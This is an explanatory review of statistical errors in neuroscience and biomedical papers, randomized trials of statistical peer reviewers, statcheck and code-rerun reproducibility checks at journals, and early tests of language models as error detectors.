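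The articles typically didn't report r, so Aarts and colleagues estimated it for 36 research questions in 18 other neuroscience data sets. It ranged from 0 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.19. Even with r = 0.10 and 13 observations per cluster, a conventional test gives a false positive nearly 20% of the time. At the mean of 0.19, the formula above gives a rate of about 28%. The rates of up to 80% mentioned in the abstract require an extreme case, such as r = 0.5 with about 100 observations per cluster.

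These rates apply to tests of effects that don't exist. They don't mean that 20% of the published findings are false, because nobody knows how many of the tested effects were real. Still, many of the findings could lose significance if the analysis accounted for clustering. In the papers with clustered data and at least five observations per cluster, 31% of the p-values were between .01 and .05. With r = 0.10 and 13 observations per cluster, a reported p-value of .01 should have been about .08.

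### What the 53% means

Researchers can have clustered data and still analyze them correctly. In *what exactly is it that 53% of neuroscience articles fail to do?* (2014), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni pointed out that a researcher can average the cells from each animal and run a t-test on the averages, which reasonably treats 10 animals as 10 observations. He asked how many of the 53% had done this and how many had treated every cell as independent.

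Aarts replied that 44% of the papers with clustered data used conventional tests on the individual observations, with an average of at least five per animal. Another 7% analysed one value per animal. For the remaining 49%, she mostly could not tell from the published information. Yarkoni concluded that at least 23% of all the papers (44% of the 53% with clustered data) contained a fairly serious error. The true share could be much higher.

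Other reviewers have also found that incomplete reporting hides the error. For *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010), Lazic read a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. He found the error in 12% of its papers and suspected it in another 36%, which didn't give enough information to decide. In the 2025 meta-analysis *Sleep deprivation and dendritic architecture*, 63% of the studies did not clearly state whether the researchers had treated neurons from the same animal as dependent. How seven studies had handled this remained unclear, so the reviewers repeated their analysis assuming that all seven had made the error. The estimated effect shrank, but the overall result did not change significantly.

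Statisticians disagree about the best remedy. Aarts and colleagues recommend multilevel models, which estimate the variation between animals and between cells separately. They warn that averaging each animal's cells can lose up to 40% of a study's statistical power. McNabb and Murayama (2021) respond in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* that the two methods are mathematically equivalent when every animal contributes the same number of cells. An auditor therefore has no reason to object to a paper that averages 20 cells from every animal.

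The false-positive rates above apply when each animal belongs to only one group, as when researchers compare mutant and normal mice. If each animal receives both treatments, differences between animals' overall levels don't produce extra false positives, but differences in how the animals respond to the treatments still can. According to a later paper by Aarts and colleagues, *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, analyzing this design with the wrong model can raise the false-positive rate or reduce power.

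Some neuroscientists who record from monkeys reject the criticism. One commented on Yarkoni's post that neurons from the same animal can reasonably count as independent and that using many neurons from one subject is standard practice. Yarkoni replied that this is fine for a claim about the animals in the study, but that 200 neurons from each of three monkeys are not 600 independent observations about monkeys in general. *Would you agree if N is three?* argues similarly that with so few animals, researchers can draw conclusions only about the sample. An auditor therefore has to read both the analysis and the claim, because whether the analysis is wrong depends on what the paper claims.

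### Counting errors by hand

These surveys rely on human judgement, so their results depend on the coding rules. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021), in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, describe their rules in unusual detail. They examined 147 articles from 2019 that reported results by sex, and asked how those articles supported claims that a treatment affected males and females differently.

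Maney and Garcia-Sifuentes first discussed 34 articles and drew up a decision tree for coding. Its questions included whether a study had treated and untreated animals of both sexes, whether the authors had tested the interaction between sex and treatment, and whether they claimed a sex-specific effect. Maney then coded every article. Garcia-Sifuentes independently coded 27 of them, three from each discipline, and the two agreed on 93% of decisions. They settled the rest by discussion.

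That is good agreement, but the figure isn't corrected for agreement by chance. If two coders each put 90% of articles in the same category at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The coders had also written the rules together, so outsiders might agree less often. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues give no agreement figure for their survey.

The choice of denominator can change the error rate even more. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney found 24 articles that claimed a sex-specific effect because the treatment effect was significant in one sex and not in the other. That is 16% of all 147 articles, 26% of the 92 with a suitable design, and 45% of the 53 that claimed such an effect. In the 2011 survey, the error appears in 15% of all articles, or 50% of those where the authors could have made it. The percentage of all articles measures how common the error is in the literature, but a percentage with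 a narrower denominator is a better measure of how often researchers handle the comparison correctly.

Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney write that the frequency of the error in neuroscience had not changed in a decade. Only nine of the articles they examined came from neuroscience journals, which is too few to support this claim.

In August 2026, Olivier, Brown and colleagues published a larger recount, *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, covering 200 studies whose titles claimed a sex- or gender-dependent effect. Fewer than a quarter presented statistical evidence consistent with the title. Dolan (2026), in *Stunning study finds most papers claiming sex differences never actually compared the sexes*, puts that share at about 18% in neuroscience and 39% in psychology. More than half of the 200 papers did not compare the sexes statistically.

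The sample leaves out many researchers who did the right test, because someone who tests the interaction and finds nothing is unlikely to put a sex difference in the title. These figures therefore don't show that the error has become more common since 2011. They also don't show that most of the claims are false. Maney, the senior researcher, told Dolan that fewer than 9% of the papers contained statistics that clearly contradicted their titles. Her team is now reanalysing the papers' data to find out how many of the claims the data support.

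### Detection by language models

Language models can read a description of an experiment, which statcheck cannot, so with them these counts might take much less work. But researchers have mostly tested them on other kinds of error. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Liu and Shah inserted one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. The models found seven of the errors, but the sample is very small and the models are now old.

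*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) comes closer to the problem of clustered data. The researchers gave several models a published paper on gesture recognition for drone rescue operations, in which the training and test data were not independent. Every model identified the flaw. This is encouraging, but the test used only one paper, with a flaw the researchers already knew about, and did not measure how often the models would raise the same objection to a sound paper.

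False alarms can be a serious problem. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three openly available models by asking them whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost all the articles, and GPT-OSS 120B in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. Some of those articles surely contain errors, but a model that flags nearly every paper doesn't help an editor choose which to check. If half the papers in a set contain an error and a model flags 90% of the set, at most 56% of its flags can be correct, compared with 50% if it flagged every paper.

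*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) more systematically inserts errors of several defined types into manuscripts and measures what affects the odds that a model detects them. One type is an invalid statistical claim, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". A model can catch that contradiction from the sentence alone, but to catch an untested interaction or ignored clustering, it has to detect that something is missing, often by combining a claim in the abstract with details in the methods section.

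None of these studies reports accuracy on the two errors that the neuroscience surveys counted. The 157 articles that Nieuwenhuis and his co-authors classified would make a useful test, because about half contain the error and half handle the comparison correctly. Testing a model on them could show both how many errors it misses and how often it flags a paper that handles the comparison correctly.

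## Randomized trials of statistical reviewers at a medical journal

A trained reader can find untested interactions and ignored clustering, so a journal might catch such errors by sending manuscripts to a statistician before publication. Trials of whether this improves papers have sent some manuscripts to a statistician, left others to the usual reviewers, and compared the results. All of these trials took place at one journal, *Medicina Clínica*, a medical weekly based in Barcelona.

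*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes the main randomized trial of statistical reviewers at a medical journal. Between May 2004 and March 2005, the journal received 327 research manuscripts, and its editors rejected 196 without outside review. The researchers randomized 129 of the rest.

### The first trial

Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers, as usual, and the researchers randomly assigned which manuscripts would also get either of two additions. About half of the manuscripts also went to a statistical reviewer from a pool of 39, of whom 16 had degrees in statistics and 13 in medicine. For about half of the manuscripts, the clinical reviewers received a letter with a short reporting checklist and references to longer ones, such as CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomized trials. In this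 2 × 2 design, manuscripts got both additions, one, or neither, so the researchers could test both on the same set of papers.

Two raters scored each manuscript as submitted and again after review and revision. They rated each of 36 items, such as study design, sample size and tables, from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 36 to 180.

The analysis covers 115 manuscripts. Manuscripts in the two groups without a statistical reviewer gained 4.5 and 4.7 points on average, and those in the two groups with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. Cobo and colleagues estimate that the statistical reviewer added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7) and the suggested checklist added 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1).

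Both intervals look about half as wide as they should be. The gains had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and 55 manuscripts had a statistical reviewer while 60 did not, so the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) = 1.2 points. The printed intervals extend 1.2 points in each direction, which is one standard error, but a 95% interval should extend 1.96 standard errors. A 95% interval for the effect of a statistical reviewer would run from roughly 3 to 8 points, still far from zero. For the checklist it would run from about −1.4 to 3.2 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

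The statistical reviewer appears to have helped more than the checklist. Comparing the two effects directly, which many of the neuroscience papers did not do with their own effects, gives a difference of 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 (p ≈ .007).

The clinical reviewers didn't have to return the checklist or say whether they had used it. The result therefore reflects the effect of suggesting a checklist to reviewers, and is weak evidence about checklists that authors must complete, such as the one at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

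The statistical reviewers significantly improved 10 of the 36 items. These four improved most:

| Item | Average score at submission | Extra gain with a statistical reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative methods | 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Clear reporting | 2.9 | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.70 |
| Study design | 2.8 | 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.64 |
| Reporting of multiple measures | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.65 |

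The other six included figures and tables, the justification of the sample size, and writing style. With 36 tests at the 0.05 level, chance would produce about two significant results, so ten is clearly more than chance would explain. The checklist significantly improved two items and worsened two others, which is not much more than chance would produce. The item on confidence intervals averaged only 1.9 at submission and is not among the ten, so the trial doesn't show that the statistical reviewers improved it, though they may have.

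### How large 5.5 points is

The average manuscript started at 84.5 points, or about 2.3 per item. A 5.5-point improvement would bring it to 90, or 2.5 per item. That improvement is 3.8% of the scale's 144-point range. Cobo and colleagues call it very small, but medium-sized compared with how much the gains varied.

Both descriptions are right because they compare the statistical reviewer's 5.5-point effect with different standard deviations. Manuscripts' scores varied widely on arrival, with a standard deviation of 19.1 points, while the changes in score during review and revision had a standard deviation of only 6.4. The effect is therefore 0.86 standard deviations of the changes (5.5/6.4) but 0.29 standard deviations of the starting scores (5.5/19.1).

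If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen manuscript with a statistical reviewer will have improved more than a randomly chosen one without about 73% of the time. Its final score will be higher only about 58% of the time, because the difference between a strong and a weak submission is usually larger than any change made in review. Editors can therefore use the changes in score to judge whether statistical reviewers do useful work, while readers can use the final scores to judge how much better the published papers are.

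Subtracting the starting score also makes the effect much easier to detect. If final scores vary as much as starting scores, comparing final scores alone would give a standard error of about 3.6 points, and a difference of 5.5 points would not be significant (p ≈ .12). A trial would need about 380 manuscripts to detect that difference 80% of the time, compared with about 45 if it used changes in score. Comparing two AI models question by question helps in the same way, by removing variation in question difficulty.

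### Raters, lost papers and an extra reviewer

Two of the study's authors, Cobo and Dominguez, rated the manuscripts. They weren't told which ones had gone to a statistical reviewer, but they might have been able to tell from the revisions. When asked to guess for the 99 accepted papers, they answered "I don't know" for 20 and guessed correctly for 61% of the others (95% confidence interval 49% to 72%). Their guesses about the checklist were right 65% of the time.

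If statistical reviewers improve a paper's statistics, raters can guess which papers had one by noticing the improvement, so guessing better than chance doesn't prove that the raters were biased. But raters who expect these papers to be better may also score them generously. When Cobo and colleagues accounted for the guesses, the estimated effect was 5.9 points (3.4 to 8.5), so the guesses don't seem to explain the result. This analysis can't rule out bias from suspicions that the raters didn't write down.

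Fourteen of the 129 manuscripts dropped out because their authors missed the deadline for revisions. Nine were among the 69 without a statistical reviewer and five among the 60 with one. The fourteen had starting scores similar to the rest, and analyses that filled in the missing final scores under different assumptions gave similar results, so the dropouts are a smaller concern than the raters.

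It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from statistical expertise, because manuscripts with a statistical reviewer had three reviewers and the others had two. A third clinician might also have improved some items, particularly organization and style. The largest gains were in quantitative methods and reporting, which suggests that expertise mattered, but separating its effect from that of an extra reviewer would require a trial with a third clinical reviewer in the control group.

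A more basic limit is that the scale measures how well a paper describes its research, so a paper with clearly described methods can rate highly even if a scoring error has made every number wrong. The trial included no reanalysis of data, so it can't show whether statistical reviewers made any result more accurate. Checking accuracy takes different work, such as rerunning the authors' code, which some journals now do. Cobo and colleagues also didn't study what the statistical reviewers asked for or whether authors complied.

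### A second trial, with requests for missing items

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) tested a more specific intervention at the same journal. Cobo, a senior statistician, compared each manuscript with the relevant reporting guideline and asked the authors for whatever was missing. For 85 of the 92 papers he used STROBE, a guideline for studies that observe patients without assigning treatments.

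His reviews contained an average of 13.5 requests each. For example, he asked authors to report 95% confidence intervals around their main estimates, and to check whether their results changed if they divided a numerical variable at a different point. He took about 28 minutes to read a paper and another 41 to draft the review.

The researchers randomized papers only after the editors had decided to ask for revisions, so the trial lost none to rejection or missed deadlines. They assigned 51 papers to the extra review and 41 to the usual process, which sometimes already included a statistician. Three junior statisticians, who also co-wrote the study, scored the papers. The main outcome was a single rating of overall quality from 1 to 5.

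Papers assigned to the extra review improved by 0.25 points more than the others (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.40 points. Four papers in the control group received the extra review by mistake, and grouping papers by the reviews they actually received gives a statistically significant difference of 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63). The 0.25 estimate is safer because it compares the groups as they were randomized. The second trial's abstract therefore says the effect was "not definitively demonstrated".

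A secondary result looks stronger, with the overall rating rising for 43% of the papers that had the extra review and 20% of those that didn't. But the raters again did better than chance at guessing which group a paper was in, getting 62% right, and a rater who favours the extra review could easily score an unchanged paper as slightly improved.

Authors were also less willing to follow the extra requests. On a scale from 1 to 5, their compliance averaged 2.7 for Cobo's requests and 3.1 for the usual reviewers' requests. Some of the missing information may have been impossible to supply, since a researcher who never calculated a sample size in advance can't honestly add the calculation afterwards.

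### The combined estimate and the citation counts

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) searched for every randomized trial of ways to improve peer review in biomedicine. They found 22, only two of which tested adding a statistical reviewer. One was the 2004–2005 trial. The other, run earlier at the same journal by largely the same team, randomized 82 manuscripts but analysed only 43.

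Bruce and colleagues' meta-analysis of the two trials found a standardized difference of 0.58 in favour of the statistical reviewer (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). It adds less evidence than readers might expect from a meta-analysis, because it included only the 62 manuscripts from the main trial whose reviewers had received no checklist. Its total was therefore 105 manuscripts, fewer than the 115 in the original analysis.

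Bruce and colleagues describe the outcome as the quality of the final manuscript, but their average effect of 0.58 fits the change in quality better. In the groups they used from the later trial, manuscripts with a statistical reviewer gained about 4.5 points more than those without one. That is 0.7 standard deviations of the changes but only 0.24 standard deviations of the starting scores. If the later trial's effect were 0.24, the earlier trial would have needed an effect above 1 to bring the average to 0.58, and the two trials would have disagreed noticeably, but Bruce and colleagues report no sign of disagreement. A reader who takes 0.58 as how much better the published papers were would therefore probably overestimate the benefit.

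The combined estimate for checklists is 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61). It mixes two very different interventions, the letter suggesting a checklist to clinical reviewers and the detailed reviews that Cobo wrote himself, so it is a poor guide to the effect of either.

In *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues (2019) avoided relying on raters by counting how often other researchers had cited the papers from both *Medicina Clínica* trials by the end of 2016. Papers that had received both a statistical review and a guideline or checklist got 43% more citations per year than papers that had received neither (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%).

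Raters' expectations can't affect citation counts, but the counts offer little support for using statistical reviewers. Most of the evidence comes from the second trial. In the first, papers with only a statistical reviewer averaged 8.4 citations, the same as papers with neither addition. In the second, 7 of the 51 papers with the extra reviews had no citations, compared with 2 of the 41 without them. Vilaró and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn against treating citations as a measure of quality.

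### Requests that don't reach the published paper

Later trials have tested interventions that take less work or are narrower, and none appears to have repeated the comparison of papers with and without a statistical reviewer. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran the two largest, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. They randomized manuscripts about clinical trials at seven journals and emailed half of the reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly. Blinded assessors then checked the 421 published papers.

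The reminder made little or no difference. In papers with trial results, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (−2.6 to 8.0). In papers describing plans for trials, the difference was 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3).

Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the reviews of 533 of these manuscripts to find where the reminder's effect was lost. Reviewers who got the email reminder asked for clarification of 21.1% of the items, compared with 13.1% for those who didn't, a difference of 8 percentage points. Among papers that the journals published, the difference was only 4.2 points, and it fell to 2.6 when only the requests that authors fulfilled were counted. Authors adequately reported just over half of the items that reviewers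 had asked about.

Statisticians' requests can be lost in the same way. *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (Hardwicke and Goodman, 2020) summarises a study of an emergency medicine journal in which many errors that statistical reviewers had pointed out remained in the published papers. Some authors said they had fixed problems when they had not. Others ignored the comments or argued against them, and no editor followed up. Some comments never reached the authors. The journal later changed its procedures. A list of errors from an audit of a model report would likewise be of little use if nobody checked the final version.

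*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020) tested a more insistent approach in a small trial at *BMJ Open*. A CONSORT specialist checked eight core items in each manuscript and sent the authors specific requests. Speich and colleagues cite this trial and Cobo's second trial as evidence that expert checks strongly improve reporting. That reading is generous, because the *BMJ Open* trial compared only 18 revised manuscripts and the main result of Cobo's trial was not statistically significant.

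Ordinary peer review seems to change statistics only a little. *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* (Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues, 2022) used a program to count statistical terms, such as "regression" and "confidence interval", in 27,467 manuscripts submitted to four Royal Society journals, which sent 11,243 of them to reviewers. Among accepted papers, half used more distinct terms after review, a quarter used fewer and a quarter used the same number. Most changes were small, typically one new term in a paper that already had about ten. Three of the journals asked reviewers specifically about statistics, but this made no noticeable difference to how much manuscripts changed.

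Garcia-Costa and colleagues acknowledge that counting terms doesn't show whether authors used them correctly. Replacing a wrong test with the right one may not change the count. They also found that editors more often rejected papers whose reviews concentrated on statistics. The study wasn't randomized, so one possible explanation is that reviewers write more about statistics when they find serious problems.

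If so, some of the value of review comes from rejecting papers, which a trial that only measures revisions can easily miss. In the first *Medicina Clínica* trial, the 16 papers rejected after review had started 15 points below the accepted ones, a gap almost three times the statistical reviewer's effect. But the statisticians don't seem to have caused more rejections, since the journal rejected 5 of the 55 papers that had a statistical reviewer and 11 of the 60 that did not.

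### How many journals use statistical reviewers

In 2017 Hardwicke and Goodman surveyed 364 leading biomedical journals and received 107 usable answers. Of these journals, 23% sent every research article to a statistical reviewer, and 34% sent at most a tenth of their articles. In a similar survey in 1998, 33% of 114 journals sent every article, so the practice had not spread in two decades. The share across all medical journals is likely to be lower, because editors who value statistical review were probably more likely to answer and less prominent journals probably use it less.

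Of the 71 editors whose journals used statistical reviewers for more than a tenth of articles, 73% said that the review led to an important change at least half of the time. This figure reflects the editors' impressions and is more favorable than the trial results. About a quarter of these editors said the review did not delay the final decision, another quarter reported a delay of less than a week, and another quarter reported more than two weeks.

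Statistical reviewers are hard to find. Just over half of the 71 journals paid them, and Hardwicke and Goodman explain that journals often have to pay because statisticians are in demand and are not reviewing for their own field. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* (2026), a summary of a British workshop, reports a shortage of statistical reviewers and little training for new ones. Hardwicke and Goodman suggest a central pool of vetted reviewers who would check papers before submission and write reports that any journal could use. Research grants could pay the fee, as they already do for open-access publication.

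## Automated and reproducibility checks at journals

Statistical reviewers are scarce, and what they find depends on their judgement. Some journals have added checks that follow a fixed procedure. A few run statcheck, the program that recomputes p-values from a paper's text. Others rerun a paper's code on its data and compare the output with the printed results.

### Two journals that adopted statcheck

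*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) examines whether published papers contain fewer inconsistent p-values after a journal makes statcheck part of peer review. Nuijten and Wicherts ran the program on more than 7,000 articles from four psychology journals, and it extracted more than 147,000 test results. Two of the journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, had adopted statcheck. The other two, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, had not, and served as matched controls.

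The controls matter because error rates can fall for reasons that affect every journal, such as better software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of inconsistent p-values fell from 10% to 4% in the journals that adopted statcheck and from 10% to 8% in the others. In a before-and-after comparison, statcheck's estimated effect would be the full 6 points. Subtracting the 2-point drop in the control journals reduces the estimate to 4 points.

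Both inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. Nuijten and Wicherts had preregistered the analysis, recording their plan beforehand, so they could not choose the method that gave the most favorable result. They still call the result preliminary support for using statcheck.

Their caution is justified, because the 147,000 test results are weaker evidence about the policy than they seem. Only two journals adopted statcheck. If something else improved at those journals in the same years, extracting more p-values would not separate its effect from statcheck's. Measuring thousands of cells from two treated animals and two untreated ones has the same problem.

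The adopting journals also changed in other ways. *Psychological Science* recruited six statistical advisers in 2016, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strengthening Psychological Science with Specialized Statistical Review*. The journals also chose to adopt statcheck, and editors who do so probably care more than most about statistical errors and may press authors about them in other ways. Control journals can't correct for changes that only the adopting journals made. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models*, a 2025 paper on addiction research, goes too far in treating it as established that using statcheck during peer review reduces errors.

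The study also used statcheck both as the intervention and to measure its effect. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, Nuijten gives the example of an author who types a t of 1.5 instead of 10.5. An author in a hurry could clear the resulting flag by changing the correct p-value, below .001, to about .14. The paper would then be consistent but wrong, and would count as an improvement in the study. Nobody knows how often this happens. Most authors would presumably notice that their main finding was no longer significant, but they might miss the change in a minor test.

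Even so, a real effect is plausible. D. Stephen Lindsay edited *Psychological Science* from 2015 to 2019. In a footnote to his editorial *A Plea to Psychology Professional Societies that Publish Journals*, Lindsay (2023) writes that when the journal began using statcheck, about 20% of the scanned manuscripts contained at least one inconsistent result. The editors told authors that they would scan their work, and the rate "dwindled to almost nothing". This is an editor's recollection, without counts or dates, and is much weaker evidence than the four-journal comparison. But it suggests that the policy might work by prompting authors to run the free program themselves before they submit, which would leave the journal with few errors to catch.

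That would make the effect hard to test in a randomized trial. A journal could run statcheck on a random half of its manuscripts, but if every author knew their manuscript might be scanned, both halves would contain fewer errors than before. The trial would measure only the benefit of correcting the remaining errors. To measure the effect of announcing the check, researchers would have to randomize whole journals, and they would need far more than four journals.

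### A paper's route through *Psychological Science*

*Psychological Science* now goes well beyond statcheck. Simine Vazire, who became editor-in-chief in January 2024, introduced a team of Statistics, Transparency, and Rigor (STAR) editors led by Tom Hardwicke. Their core role is to confirm that articles contain enough information for other scientists to verify the claims, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Vazire Outlines Goals for Transparency, Diversity in Psychological Science*.

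In its submission guidelines, *Psychological Science* (2026) requires authors to post their data, study materials and analysis scripts in a public repository when they submit. The data must include observations that the authors later excluded, and the scripts must cover every step from the raw data to the numbers in the paper. A file of instructions should explain how to run the scripts, which software versions they need and which output belongs to which result. Authors list all this in a transparency statement, study by study. The journal also tells authors who use significance tests to run statcheck on the manuscript.

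At least two members of the editorial team usually read the anonymized paper. If either thinks it has a reasonable chance, it goes to two or more outside reviewers. An editor who is satisfied after that accepts the paper conditionally. The STAR editors then try to reproduce the results by running the scripts on the data, and the paper has to pass this check before final acceptance. Checking this late avoids spending hours on papers that the journal will reject anyway, but it also means that the outside reviewers judge the paper before anyone has reproduced its results.

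Authors who can't share their data may ask for an exemption, which the editors consider case by case. The editors are more receptive to reasons that serve the public or the research participants, such as protecting people's identities, than to reasons that serve the authors or the data's owners. Under that rule, a developer withholding questions about bioweapons would have a better case than one protecting a commercial secret.

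The guidelines give no failure rates or waiting times for the STAR check, though they state that good documentation can markedly shorten the wait. The April 2019 issue of *Psychological Science*, published before the journal introduced the check, gives some indication of what it might have found. It was the journal's first issue in which every research article carried a badge for open data. For *What's in a Badge* (2023), Crüwell and colleagues had 12 researchers try to reproduce the issue's results, with at least three working on each article. All 14 articles supplied some data, but only six supplied code. The researchers rated one article exactly reproducible, and Lindsay reports that they rated three more as essentially reproducible with minor deviations.

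Four out of 14 is 29%, but with so few articles the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 58%. Patricia Bauer, the editor at the time of publication, also pointed out that the badge did not require code and that the researchers had not contacted the authors. Some of the ten failures may therefore have been correct results with poor instructions. The STAR check requires code and happens before acceptance, when authors have good reason to answer questions. Its failure rate should be lower, but the 2019 issue is not enough to estimate by how much.

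Posting data does not mean that anyone has checked it. During Lindsay's editorship, people found serious errors in several data sets that authors had posted online. Some of the papers were retracted and others were corrected.

### What rerunning the code can reveal

A rerun covers every number the code produces, including the tables and means that statcheck skips. It can also expose unreported decisions. Lindsay describes how Chalkia and colleagues tried to repeat a well-known experiment on fear memories, published in *Nature* in 2010. Early on, few of their participants met the original paper's criteria for inclusion, so they reanalysed the original data. They tried the exclusion rules in the paper, the rules in a later addendum and no exclusions at all. None gave results that fit the paper's conclusions. Only the exclusions that the original team had reportedly made, partly on qualitative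 judgement, gave a similar pattern, and even then the critical interaction was not statistically significant.

A check before publication would have caught this only if it had started from the full data, including the excluded observations, which *Psychological Science* asks authors to supply. If the authors had supplied a file with participants already removed, their code would have run and its output would have matched the paper.

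A successful rerun also doesn't show that the analysis is right. If a script treats 200 cells from 10 animals as 200 independent observations, the rerun gives the same misleading p-value as the paper. Someone who reads the code with the study design in mind can see the mistake, which is often not visible in the paper's text. But that kind of reading is a statistician's job, and the person who reruns the code may only be comparing numbers. A rerun doesn't detect invented data either. Lindsay calls reproducibility "a low bar" and deliberately leaves the suitability of the analysis out of his proposal.

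### The economists' data editor

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other journals, has run a similar check on a much larger scale since 2019. Its data editor, Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, set up a laboratory that now handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*.

Authors submit a replication package with the data, the code, instructions for combining them and a list of known problems. The laboratory checks whether the authors say in the paper where their data came from, whether they have included everything they may legally share, and whether the code reproduces the tables and figures (Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Data Editor*). The staff do this without talking to the authors and then write a report. If something needs fixing, the authors revise and resubmit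 the package until it is acceptable. The paper counts as forthcoming only after that (AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next*), so authors can't ignore the report as easily as some authors at the emergency medicine journal ignored their statistical reviewers.

The laboratory has received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript. Most papers need no more than two rounds. *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, a talk from April (Vilhuber, 2025), gives almost as many reports for only 2,389 manuscripts, or 1.9 each, so one of the totals is probably wrong. On either count, many papers went back to their authors at least once. A missing file or an unclear instruction can send a package back even if every result in the paper is correct, so these figures are not error rates.

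Undergraduates do almost all of the checking. The laboratory has employed 201 of them, each with about 20 hours of training, along with seven graduate students and three research assistants who had already graduated. Most are Cornell students, and some have no connection to the economics department. They can do the work because they run code and compare its output with the paper, without having to decide whether the economists chose the right model. The AEA pays the students' wages, and Cornell contributes tuition waivers and computing time. Vilhuber expects the AEA to cut the budget in the coming years.

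Economists often use confidential data, such as tax records, that the laboratory can't download. The American Economic Association's (AEA) *Data and Code Availability Policy* still requires the programs that prepare the data. Economists must also explain how others could get access and document how they processed the data, though they may black out parts of the code. About a dozen times a year, for only around 3% of the laboratory's yearly articles, a third party with access runs the check according to the AEA's protocol. Vilhuber says the third party's credibility rests on trust, transparency and common methods. This arrangement lets a journal check results without seeing the data itself.

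### Costs and yield

The checks differ mainly in what they demand from authors and in who has to do the work:

| | Statcheck | Rerunning the code |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from authors | The text, with test results in APA style | Data, code and instructions |
| Cost to the journal | Free and nearly instant, plus time to examine each flag | Hours of work per paper, often with a second round |
| Can find | p-values that don't match their test statistics | Printed numbers that the code doesn't produce, missing files, some undisclosed exclusions |
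| Can miss | Most tables, unusual formats, anything wrong before the p-value | False data, unsuitable analyses, analyses that the authors left out |

When Hardwicke and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of articles from the journal *Cognition*, most articles took several hours of expert work and some took as many as 25, with repeated messages to the authors. Checking 400 papers a year would be about one full-time job at 5 hours per paper and about five full-time jobs at 25. Announced checks might get faster over time, because authors would tidy their files before submitting. Lindsay predicts that the rate of irreproducible papers would soon fall sharply, as he says the rate of statcheck errors did.

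Lindsay wants a psychological society to pay a statistical adviser for a pilot study of the benefits and drawbacks. He expects it to find scripts that don't run, unreported exclusions and some fatal errors. He also expects longer delays, annoyed authors and "a major pain in the ass". He has made a joking bet that serious problems won't prove rare.

One medical journal has published the kind of figures such a pilot would produce. *The changing roles of scientific journals* reports that *The Journal of Clinical Investigation* screened 200 manuscripts before publication over seven months in 2018 and 2019, and found statistical problems in 28.5% of them and problematic images in 27.5%. The percentages don't show how serious the statistical problems were, but the journal had authors make corrections and withdrew only two acceptances, which suggests that most of the problems were fixable. Fixing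 them before publication is much easier than issuing corrections afterwards.

None of these procedures reliably catches an analysis that runs correctly but doesn't suit the data, and the AEA has now turned to AI for help with technical mistakes. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with Refine, the maker of an AI-assisted checking tool. The journals will use the tool on papers that editors have invited authors to revise, or are seriously considering for an invitation. They won't use it to screen submissions in bulk or judge their importance. *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* (Rousseau, 2026) reports that authors in a pilot were overwhelmingly in favour, but gives no count of errors found or false alarms raised. Authors may address only the suggestions they find useful. That protects them from false alarms, which are common when language models look for errors, but it also lets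 them dismiss a correct objection without the journal's agreement.

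## Missing statistics in AI research papers

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the main fault in many of their papers is that they report scores without a test statistic, a p-value or an uncertainty interval.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) summarises two surveys of language-processing research that predate today's chatbots. In 2018, Dror and colleagues surveyed papers from a leading conference and a leading journal in the field and found that authors routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. In 2020, Card and colleagues showed that many standard test sets had too little statistical power to detect the improvements that papers claimed.

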